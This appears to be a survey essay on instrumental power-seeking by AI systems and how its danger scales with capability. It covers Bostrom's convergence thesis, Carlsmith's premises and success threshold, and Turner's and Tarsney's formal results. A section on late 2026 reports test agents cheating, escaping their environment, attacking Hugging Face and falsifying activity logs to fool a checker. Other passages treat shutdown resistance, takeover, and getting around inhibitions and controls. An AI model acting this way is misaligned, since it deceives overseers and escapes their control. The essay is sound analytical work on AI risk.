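# How the harm from an AI system's instrumental power-seeking depends on its capability

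## The argument and its terms

An agent seeks power instrumentally when it wants power only as a means to its other goals. For example, a researcher who wants to cure a disease wants a laboratory, a budget and some say over hiring, and would want much the same things to design a bridge. Since 2008, a number of computer scientists and philosophers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems would have similar reasons to seek power, almost regardless of their goals, and that a capable enough system could gain so much power that humans no longer controlled their own future. Other philosophers dispute nearly every step of the argument.

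How much harm such behaviour would do depends heavily on what the system can do, as two questions show. The first is whether human history is evidence about what a more capable system could achieve. Humans have sought power for thousands of years, some of them ruthlessly, and nobody has come to rule the world, but that may be only because every would-be ruler faced opponents of roughly equal ability. The second is whether the system's goal would give it a reason to cause severe harm. The best-known illustrations of AI risk involve a system with an unlimited goal, typically a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can. It is much less obvious that a system would have such a reason if its goal were modest and could be almost fully met with few resources, such as making a single paperclip.

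### Capability and power

Capability here means how well a system can carry out tasks that bring influence in the world, such as research, planning, hacking and persuasion. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) counts a system's capability as "advanced", roughly, if it outperforms the best humans at some set of such tasks. The definition doesn't require consciousness or humanlike desires. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) add that it doesn't require a single scale of general intelligence either, since only skill at tasks useful for gaining power matters.

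Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes with high probability. It depends on an agent's position as well as its skill. Position includes money, access, allies, legal authority, control of machinery, and what others can do in response.

An AI system's capability and its power can differ greatly. A program might find flaws in software faster than any human expert, but run on a computer with no network connection, answer questions from only one engineer, and stop when she closes the window. It would be very capable and have almost no power. A simple controller that decides how much electricity each of two towns receives could not write a letter, yet both towns depend on it. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

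More capable AI systems tend to gain more power, but capability isn't the only source of power. Bales and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI systems might come to have a lot of it. Systems with far greater cognitive abilities than people might make money on the stock market, invent military technologies or run sophisticated misinformation campaigns. Software is also easy to copy, so a large population of merely competent systems could acquire power by cooperating. And humans might hand power over because the systems are useful, as when a military lets software control its drones. The second and third routes don't require any individual system to be better than people at anything, so the potential for harm can grow even if individual systems become no more capable. Carlsmith also warns that the amount of real-world power a given skill brings may shift dramatically as technology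 and society change.

### Goals, power-seeking and takeover

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve something else. In the risk argument, power-seeking means gaining or keeping power in ways that the system's designers did not intend. A trading program that accumulates money for its owner, as designed, is not power-seeking in this sense.

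Carlsmith narrows this further, to unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives, which he calls misaligned behaviour. Such behaviour is competent, and he compares it to an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price has a problem with its competence, not its objectives.

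Misaligned behaviour doesn't always involve seeking power, as Carlsmith illustrates with an AI system that controls an electrical grid. Suppose a flaw in its objectives leads it to send electricity only to town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but the engineers will notice, and the system does nothing to stop them from replacing it. If it instead breaks into other computers to get more processing power for its calculations, or blocks the engineers' attempts to remove it, it is seeking power. When a system doesn't seek power, the harm it can do by malfunctioning is limited by the power it already has, and it won't resist losing that power when people intervene. Power-seeking weakens both protections, and how much it weakens them depends on how good the system is at it.

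Takeover is the extreme case, in which one or more AI systems gain control of the world. Disempowerment is humans' partial or complete loss of control over their future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, introduced the term decisive strategic advantage for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. Such an advantage belongs to a particular agent or coalition, but humans could also become disempowered through the combined effect of many systems, none of which dominates the rest. Carlsmith's argument depends only on the combined effect, so even if history gave excellent grounds for thinking that no single agent will ever rule the world, that would not address part of his worry.

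### Where the idea came from

The modern form of the argument goes back to *The basic AI drives*, a conference paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008). Omohundro argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful. His example is a chess-playing robot, which he argues will be dangerous unless its designers take special care.

The argument applies to any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, such as a robot whose goal is to win at chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more games, so by its own standard almost anything that prevents this is an improvement. Better algorithms would improve every future game, so it has a reason to modify itself. New goals would spoil every future game by its present standard, so it has a reason to protect its current ones. Space, time, matter and energy help with nearly any project. In *AGI-08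 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, Omohundro concludes that the robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, with no built-in concern for who gets hurt.

Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. In a later note, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he allowed exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, to which the logic doesn't apply, but he considered them irrelevant to most real systems.

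He also needed a reason to think that real AI systems, which may be muddled, would come to resemble this single-minded planner, and he borrowed one from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such flaws before anyone exploits them. The limit of this process is an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent scores each possible outcome, weights the scores by probability and picks the action with the highest total.

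Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the underlying idea but stated it more carefully. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull. People with very different aims all have a reason to file a tax return, for example, without feeling any drive to do so. He also was not convinced that agents must remove every inconsistency, since an agent that expects never to meet a clever exploiter loses little by having a few.

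Bostrom's paper defends two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so a highly intelligent system could have no final goal except calculating the decimals of pi. If the thesis is right, capability alone does not guarantee that a system will be benevolent.

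The other is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom states that there are several instrumental values whose attainment would raise the chance of the agent achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". From this he infers that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". (The step from useful to pursued is one that critics have since attacked.) He lists five of these values:

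- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent's final goals stay as they are
- cognitive enhancement
- better technology
- more resources

None of the five instrumental goals is unconditional. One of Bostrom's counterexamples is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs.

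Capability was part of this thesis from the start. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise that an instrumental reason applies to it, and whether acquiring resources is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do with them and how hard they are to get. Bostrom grants that expansion may often not be worth the effort for an agent without advanced technology, and that the same may hold for an agent competing against others of similar power. The strongest conclusions in his paper concern a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals or opposition, which can therefore set global policy alone. His reasoning gives much less guidance about systems that are somewhat more capable than people and surrounded by competitors, which are likely to come first.

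In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found these arguments intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to express them mathematically.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A claim about what agents have reason to do supports a prediction of catastrophe only with further premises. Carlsmith tried to supply all of them, without assuming that AI systems maximise a utility function. His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. The philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the argument, added the labels used below in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) to show exactly where he thinks it fails.

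1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capability, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build versions that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build versions that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
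4. Power-Seeking: some deployed systems will in fact seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total as a benchmark.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

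Possibility includes a capability threshold by definition, but Carlsmith deliberately set it low. He wanted a condition that dangerous systems would have to meet, and he accepts that some systems that meet it would pose little threat, even in large numbers. How much harm would follow is addressed in Power-Seeking and Disempowerment. A system has to be quite effective for its unintended pursuit of power to do a trillion dollars of damage, and far more effective, alone or with other systems, for people to lose the ability to correct the problem at all. Someone could accept that AI systems will seek power, and even that they will do that much damage, but still reject Disempowerment on the grounds that humans would contain them.

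The remaining premises depend less directly on capability. Much of the reason to expect Incentives to hold is that capable systems are useful. Alignment Difficulty is mostly about whether designers can control what a system aims at. Catastrophe is a value judgement, and greater capability would not make it truer.

Carlsmith assigns each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so that the probability of the whole is a product:

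P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He calls the original estimate subjective and highly unstable, but its breakdown still shows that most of his doubt was about what would happen after capable systems became possible. He gave Possibility, the premise that such systems can be built by 2070, a probability of about 65%. If that premise holds, his 2021 figures imply a chance of catastrophe by 2070 of about 0.05 / 0.65, or 8%.

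### AI agents in late 2026

Carlsmith thought that the AI systems that existed when he wrote lacked the relevant kind of planning, an understanding of their strategic situation, or both. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, did plan, but its model of the world covered only the game. It was unclear whether the language model GPT-3 planned at all.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking problems, some of which, by mistake, had no legitimate solution. More than 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board and used it to coordinate cheating. Hundreds of them broke out of the test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some falsified the records of their own activity, apparently because they expected an automated checker to read them. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations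 that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the episode in August.

This behaviour is hard to describe without referring to plans, or to some understanding of how access and oversight affected the task. The agents therefore seem to have had, at least in part, two of the three properties in Carlsmith's first premise. The episode is weaker evidence for the third, advanced capability, because a successful break-in does not show that the agents were better at hacking than the best human attackers. A test that went wrong is also a poor measure of capability, since it shows some things these agents could do in July 2026 but not how much more they could have done.

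## Whether agents will pursue power because it is useful

Power would help most people with most of their goals, yet few people spend their lives trying to get as much of it as they can. Anyone who predicts that AI systems will do so has to explain the difference. Thorstad therefore splits Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis into two claims, and adds a stronger one that he thinks the risk argument needs:

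- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

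Thorstad illustrates the gaps with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, so Goal Realization is true of it. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals won't necessarily do something just because it would help with one of them. He does pursue money to some extent, since he hopes to receive a salary every month, but that is far from robbing banks, and further still from seeking total control over humanity. He thinks most people would find world domination unappealing as well as out of reach.

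The philosopher Gallow draws the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. He warns that talk of "incentives" obscures this distinction, because saying that an AI system has an incentive to acquire resources may mean either that having them would help it or that trying to get them would be rational.

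Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would have to give up less to acquire resources and technology. He answers that what counts as giving something up depends on what the agent wants, so the reply assumes something about its desires. This seems right about time and effort. But the chance of failure also depends on what the agent can do, so greater capability can strengthen the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit even when nobody knows the agent's goals. Greater capability would not overcome scruples like Thorstad's about the bank.

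In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin criticizes even Goal Realization. Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support any dangerous form of convergence.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Several researchers have tried to replace these informal arguments with proofs. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. The model has a finite number of states, and at each step the agent picks an action that takes it to another state. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy specifies the agent's action in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy would yield more reward.

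The running example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent has three moves. It can shut down, which puts it in a state it can never leave. It can go left, into a room with two spots, where it can stay at one indefinitely but can only pass through the other. Or it can go right, into a room where it can stay indefinitely at either of two spots. It can't come back from either room.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent could collect from there onwards, averaged over possible reward functions:

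POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward from state s under an optimal policy, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. R(s) is the reward for the current state, which is subtracted because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1, and E is the average over reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down receives the same random number forever, which averages 1/2. At either spot on the right, the agent can choose the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3, so both spots have more power than shutdown.

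Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" in an unusual sense because there are infinitely many reward functions. They take any one reward function and consider every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states. "Most" reward functions favour going right over going left if, for every starting function, at least as many reshuffles favour right as favour left.

The proof depends on a symmetry. Whatever the agent can do in the left room, it can also do in the right room once the spots are relabeled. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the two rooms' rewards makes right strictly better. Each reward function that favors left therefore has a matching one that favors right, so at least as many favor right as favor left. Sometimes more favor right, because the agent can also stay at the second spot on the right, which has no counterpart on the left.

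In this small world, the margin between right and left can be slight for a patient agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run. If one state is worth one point and the others nothing, two of the eight possible placements favour right, two favour left, one favours shutdown and three make no difference. If one state is worth two points and another is worth one, 22 of the 56 arrangements favour right over left and 20 favour left over right.

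The margin against shutdown is larger: staying on beats shutting down by four to one in the one-point case, and by more in worlds with more places to end up. In Pac-Man, a player who survives the next move can still reach thousands of long-run situations. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward avoids dying immediately. Most of those reward functions are very different from the game's real score.

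Optimal agents do not necessarily seek power. Turner and colleagues construct a world in which one path leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. When rewards are random, the path to more power is optimal only a third of the time.

The theorem assumes perfect play, so it can't show what changes as an agent improves, but an example in the same paper's appendix does. An agent that goes left can easily reach either of two outcomes. If it goes right, nearly all of an astronomical number of actions lead to a single outcome, but one action leads to a second outcome and another leads to a third. An agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find those two actions. It therefore has two usable outcomes on the left and one on the right, so with random rewards its power is 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right. An agent that understands the whole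 environment can choose among all three outcomes on the right, which gives it a power of 3/4 there. Greater capability raises the agent's power without any change in the world, and makes going right, rather than left, the power-seeking choice.

Later work relaxed the assumption of perfect play. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to any decision-making that depends on the expected utility of outcomes, and more broadly to agents that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward function. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner therefore predicts that, insofar as trained systems optimise the reward they were trained on, they will tend to seek power for most settings of that reward.

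### What the theorem leaves open

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes its use. His simplest objection is that a tendency to avoid shutdown isn't a tendency to disempower people. Power in this model means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so even an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they state that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

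Another objection uses a thought experiment in which designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states through which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. Each state is some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than either room, and by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would go there, the danger is easy to remove. But perhaps a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them alike. In that case, Thorstad argues, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do, including whether they will avoid shutdown.

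This exposes a weakness in the theorem, because the number of states in a model depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one division over another. The weakness doesn't affect Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, which never relied on counting states. A robot that wants to win real games of chess can't win any in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland is divided into.

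Thorstad's deepest objection is to reshuffling an agent's values. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3, each spot on the left at 2, each spot on the right at 1, and everything else at 0. This agent will shut down, but if the 3 were swapped with one of the 1s, it would go right. Since the agent acts on the values it has, the reshuffled values matter only if it could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would rob her, but it isn't just luck that Thorstad doesn't have the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her produces many more harmful reshuffles without making him any more dangerous.

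Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls the underlying assumption "designer neutrality", because the model leaves out the people who choose what to reward. Turner and colleagues concede much of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some reshuffles are likelier than others, but they think it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is then about how reliably training produces the goals that designers want, and the theorem can't settle that. (Thorstad is optimistic, partly because he expects capable systems to understand what people mean.)

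### Agents with random desires

Gallow accepts the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she would be more likely to make than chance would predict. Each way the world could turn out has a number for how much she likes it, and knowing one of these numbers doesn't help predict another.

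For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing new technology first would just keep them waiting. In a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. Biases appear when there are more acts to choose from, or a series of choices to make. Gallow finds three:

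- Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance.
- She tends to preserve her present desires.
- She tends to prefer acts that give her more choices later.

The first bias has a statistical cause. The value of an act with one certain outcome is a single random number, which may be very high or very low. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of many random numbers, so it usually falls near the middle. When Sia picks the best of several acts, the chosen act is therefore more likely to be one with an extreme value.

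Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources, so his result supports only one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes that item too, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

Gallow distinguishes Sia's bias towards more choices from a bias towards power, and the bias towards more choices may conflict with her preference for certainty. In an online discussion of a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, he explains that Sia is more likely to choose an act that opens up further choices because more of her possible plans include it, but less likely to choose it because it leaves more to chance. He doesn't know which effect is stronger in a given decision. A commenter thought it clear that most agents with random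 goals would gain power early and use it later, but Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what they would do.

His negative findings depend on how random Sia's desires are. An agent that wants paperclips will value a world with a million of them about as much as a world with a million and one, but Sia's desires have no such pattern. General-purpose means such as money or energy may well be more useful to agents whose desires do have one, so Sia's lack of bias towards resources is only weak evidence about agents with recognisable goals.

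### Comparing positions by power

Tarsney (2025) thinks there is more truth in the convergence thesis than Gallow and Thorstad found. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* tries to state the thesis without assuming reinforcement learning or any particular environment. It starts from a decision tree, a diagram of the choices an agent will face, the chance events that may intervene and the final outcomes. A strategy is a plan for every choice in the tree, and each strategy produces a lottery, a list of the possible outcomes with their probabilities. Tarsney describes an agent's position at any point in the tree by the set of lotteries it can still choose from, and a wider set means more power.

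Suppose a government will build a hospital in one of three towns, A, B or C. An agent with no influence faces one lottery, with a 1/3 chance for each town. Suppose the agent then gains a friend in the ministry who can raise A's chance to 1/2, leaving B and C with 1/4 each. The agent can still do nothing, so it has kept its old lottery and gained new ones. Tarsney calls this kind of increase in power "inclusion". The friend is useful if the agent values A above the average of B and C, and otherwise makes no difference.

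Next suppose the agent has money instead, and can raise the probability of any one of the three towns to 1/2. Starting from the old lottery, it can now shift some probability from any town to any other. The old lottery lies strictly inside the new set of available lotteries, which Tarsney calls interiority. An agent that values A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0 had an expected utility of 0.5 without influence. By backing A, it gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three towns would gain.

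Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals with a random utility function. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position with more power in the sense of inclusion, because agents that benefit from the position choose it and the rest pick at random. If the position has more power in the sense of interiority, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

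These results support some of the items that Gallow's did not. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually have had the same lottery alive by doing nothing. An agent can ignore free information, so having it never narrows the set of available lotteries. Money or energy that helps with any project comes close to interiority. Tarsney admits that these results are idealised, because real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. That probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Gallow. Survival is attractive when it requires no sacrifice, but an agent may have to give up something it wants to survive.

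Tarsney therefore tries a looser comparison that ignores which outcomes a position covers. By this measure, an agent that can choose between A and B has more power than one that can only get C. If every ranking of the towns is equally likely, C ranks first a third of the time, so two-thirds of agents would prefer the choice between A and B. But in general, this version of inclusion guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less. Under the matching version of interiority, the agent is more likely than not to choose more power.

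Many positions still can't be ranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking is possible without more information about the agent's goals. His proof compares two kinds of influence. With ten towns instead of three, one position lets the agent rule out any one town, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one town three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is easy to please values nine towns at 1 and one at 0, so it mainly wants to block the bad one. An agent that is hard to please values one town at 1 and the rest at 0. The table gives each agent's expected utility in these two positions and in a much stronger one.

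| What the agent can do | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out any one town | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Make any one town three times as likely as each other town | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Give any one town a 99% chance | 0.999 | 0.99 |

The two agents disagree about which of the weaker positions is better. Nobody can predict what a random agent would choose without knowing which kind is more common.

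### Near-absolute power

The last row of the table comes close to what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, because it can have whatever it wants most. Real agents will never have quite this much power, but expected utility changes smoothly as the probabilities of outcomes change, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

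Tarsney allows two exceptions. First, an agent may already expect to do very well without seeking power. The easy-to-please agent in the table, for example, does slightly better by ruling out the bad town than by taking near-absolute control. Second, an agent may have to give up too much to attempt it. Whether either exception applies depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, so the next section works out an agent's success threshold.

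The prediction that agents will pursue power is therefore strongest for agents with a good chance of getting almost all of it. An agent that could gain only a little influence faces a trade-off like those in the first two rows, where the convergence thesis may yield no prediction. Tarsney expects the same in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power, and seeking more carries great risks and rules out things they may want, such as a quiet private life. As an agent becomes more capable relative to everyone who might stop it, its possible gains become more like those in the last row, and its particular goals matter less to the prediction. This suggests that finding no interest in power in weak systems would be poor evidence about much stronger ones.

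The whole analysis assumes that agents maximise expected utility. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption, and he is sceptical of the argument, which Omohundro also used, that agents must come to behave this way or suffer avoidable losses. An agent might also dislike seeking power and turn down a position that would serve its other goals. Tarsney replies that if nothing is known about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. But designers can train a system to dislike it, and they have good reason to try. Thorstad's objection to random reshuffles applies here too, and Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be even roughly random.

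One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. So an AI system with near-absolute power could leave people's power intact only if it were willing to defer to them. Its willingness depends on its goals, which the convergence thesis doesn't specify.

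## When an attempt at power is worth the risk to an agent

An agent can see that power would be useful and still not try to get it, because the attempt might fail or because the agent already has most of what it wants. In notes from 2024, which he revised for an essay in 2025, Carlsmith tried to set out when an attempt would make sense. He thought much of the writing on AI risk, including his own 2021 report, was too vague about how an AI system would weigh an incentive to seek power against its reasons not to.

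### What an agent must be like to seek power

Carlsmith's first conditions concern planning. The agent must be able to search through possible plans, compare them and carry one out. Its planning must also drive what it does. For example, a language model might write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects. The agent must then stick to its plan, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops going.

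To seek power, an agent must also consider plans that involve doing so. Most employees never think about embezzling from their company, and would reject the idea at once if they did. A sociopath who feels no guilt might never think about robbing his elderly neighbour, but would do it if the idea occurred to him. Carlsmith considers it more worrying to rely on an oversight like the sociopath's, because people would be safe only as long as a superintelligent system kept overlooking a plan it would want to carry out.

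Other conditions concern motivation. The agent must care at least a little about what happens in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other computers, even if the extra processing power would help a lot. The length of time needed depends on how quickly the agent can get power and use it, so a more capable agent could have a reason to seek power during tasks that are too short for a weaker one.

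Carlsmith expects AI agents to meet these conditions, or something close to them, by default. Companies want agents that can run a science experiment or a business, and such agents have to plan and care about results. He thought the agents of early 2025 already met many of the conditions, at least weakly. He was less sure how far ahead future agents would look. Helping a company grow over five years requires some patience, but he saw no strong commercial reason to build an agent that cares about the whole future. An agent might come to care about it anyway, for example if its designers trained it to avoid harm and didn't expect it to count harm in the distant future.

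### Five factors in the decision

Even an agent that meets all these conditions needs a good enough reason to act. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. He compares her best way of seeking power with her best benign option, which is to keep doing her job. Five factors affect her choice:

- Satisfaction is how much she values her best benign option. It depends on things like her salary and how much she enjoys the work.
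- Ambition is how much she values what she would have if she succeeded. She would have $10 million, but she would also have to leave her normal life, move abroad and take on a new identity.
- Inhibition is how much she dislikes what she would have to do to succeed, which includes lying and stealing.
- Failure aversion is how much she dislikes the outcomes in which she tries and fails. Failing to get into the payment system might not be so bad if nobody noticed, but getting caught would be.
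- Probability of success is how likely she thinks she is to get away with it. In the example, she thinks her chances are about even.

An agent's ambition depends on what it would win. Carlsmith compares some AI takeovers to a conquest in which a country could take its neighbour only by destroying the neighbour's people and infrastructure. The conqueror might have little use for the ruined country, even if it would have wanted a thriving one.

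People can try to change any of these factors. Carlsmith calls shaping what an agent wants "motivation control", and shaping what it can do and what would follow "option control". Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that it's wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI safety pay too much attention to two extremes: a system so trustworthy that it could safely have any amount of power, and a system with options so limited that its motives don't matter.

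### The success threshold

A simple formula combines the five factors. Let S be the value of success to the agent, after subtracting the cost of whatever it has to do to get there. Let F be the value of failure, B the value of the best benign option and p the probability of success. An agent that maximises expected utility will make the attempt if

p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

If success is better than failure, this is the same as

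p > (B − F) / (S − F)

The right-hand side is the success threshold, which measures where the best benign option falls on a scale from failure to success. If the employee places her present job more than halfway up that scale, her threshold is above 50%, and an even chance of getting away with the theft isn't enough.

Ambition and inhibition both affect S. Inhibition can also affect F, because an agent that lies and then fails has still lied. If B is greater than S, the agent prefers its benign option to success, so it won't make the attempt however likely it is to succeed.

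The table shows the thresholds for several agents. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Agent | Success (S) | Best benign option (B) | Failure (F) | Success threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1% |
| Contented | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 90% |
| Ambitious and very averse to failure | 1 | 0.01 | −1 | 50.5% |
| Contented and very averse to failure | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 95% |
| Contented and inhibited | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | No attempt is worthwhile |

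The ambitious agent gets so little from its benign option that a 2% chance of success is enough for it to try. The contented agent would be risking 0.9 to gain another 0.1. Making failure worse raises the chance of success the ambitious agent needs from 1% to about 50%, but hardly changes the chance the contented agent needs. Even so, Carlsmith urges great caution about making failure worse for AI systems, for ethical and practical reasons.

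An agent can also have a high threshold for one kind of power and a low one for another. Suppose the contented agent could take some extra computing power without permission. Success would be worth 0.92 to it. If it failed, it would lose only some of its access, an outcome worth 0.89. Its threshold is (0.9 − 0.89) / (0.92 − 0.89), or about 33%. An agent that would need a 90% chance of success to attempt a takeover might therefore readily break smaller rules.

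Human misconduct fits this pattern. Crawford (2023), who doubts that AI systems will seek power on a dramatic scale, observes that people who abuse a position of trust mostly take bribes, overbill clients or fake data, and don't try to take over the world. This is a fair reason to expect petty misconduct from AI systems first. It is weaker evidence of what a system would do with a good chance of taking over, because the people Crawford describes never had one.

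The value of the benign option depends partly on how people treat the agent. Imagine an agent that wants only to keep doing its assigned job, and cares about each day of work 1% less than the day before. If nobody will ever shut it down, its future is worth 100 times as much to it as one day's work. If there is a 1% chance each day that somebody will shut it down, its future is worth only about 50 times as much. Suppose a successful attempt at power would remove this risk and a failed one would lead to immediate shutdown. The attempt is then worth the risk if its chance of success is above about 50%, even though the agent only wants to keep doing its job.

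The formula is simpler than Carlsmith's framework. He assumes that agents give more weight to likelier outcomes, but not that they strictly maximise expected utility. He also notes that the factors may not be fully separate. Someone might refuse an option because choosing it over the alternative would be greedy, and scoring each outcome separately would not capture that. Because p is the agent's own estimate, an overconfident agent may make an attempt that is unlikely to work and do a lot of damage before it fails.

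### When success is nearly certain

According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments for AI risk mostly avoid these complications by imagining a superintelligent system with a decisive strategic advantage. The system he describes could take over the world very easily and in many different ways, which is somewhat more than Bostrom's definition requires. A system in that position would face a much simpler decision, though whether any system could get there is a separate question.

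A system that was nearly certain to succeed could almost ignore the possibility of failure. If its chance of success were 99.99%, even a failure worth −100 would reduce the expected value of the attempt by only about 0.01.

Second, having many possible plans makes it easier for a system to get around its inhibitions. A capable system with a firm rule against lying might find a plan that misleads people without involving anything it counts as a lie. Writers on AI safety call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, because blocking one plan leads the system to a similar plan that isn't blocked. Carlsmith points out that a system could be nearly certain to succeed by one route and have no other. An inhibition against that route might still stop it.

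Without either complication, the system only has to value success slightly more than its best benign option, so a very weak form of instrumental convergence is enough to predict an attempt. Tarsney also found the prediction strongest for near-absolute power. Even the contented agent in the table would try, since its threshold is only 90%.

The step about inhibitions is less secure than the step about failure. Carlsmith suggests that if designers had good control over a system's inhibitions, they could forbid takeover itself and also cover most of the routes to it with rules against lying, manipulation, hacking and anything people would disapprove of at the time. The system would then need a plan that broke none of these rules. Greater capability would help it find loopholes, but wouldn't by itself give it a reason to break a rule it cared about. How well the rules worked would depend on whether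 training had given the system those inhibitions or only taught it to behave as if it had them.

### When the system could easily fail

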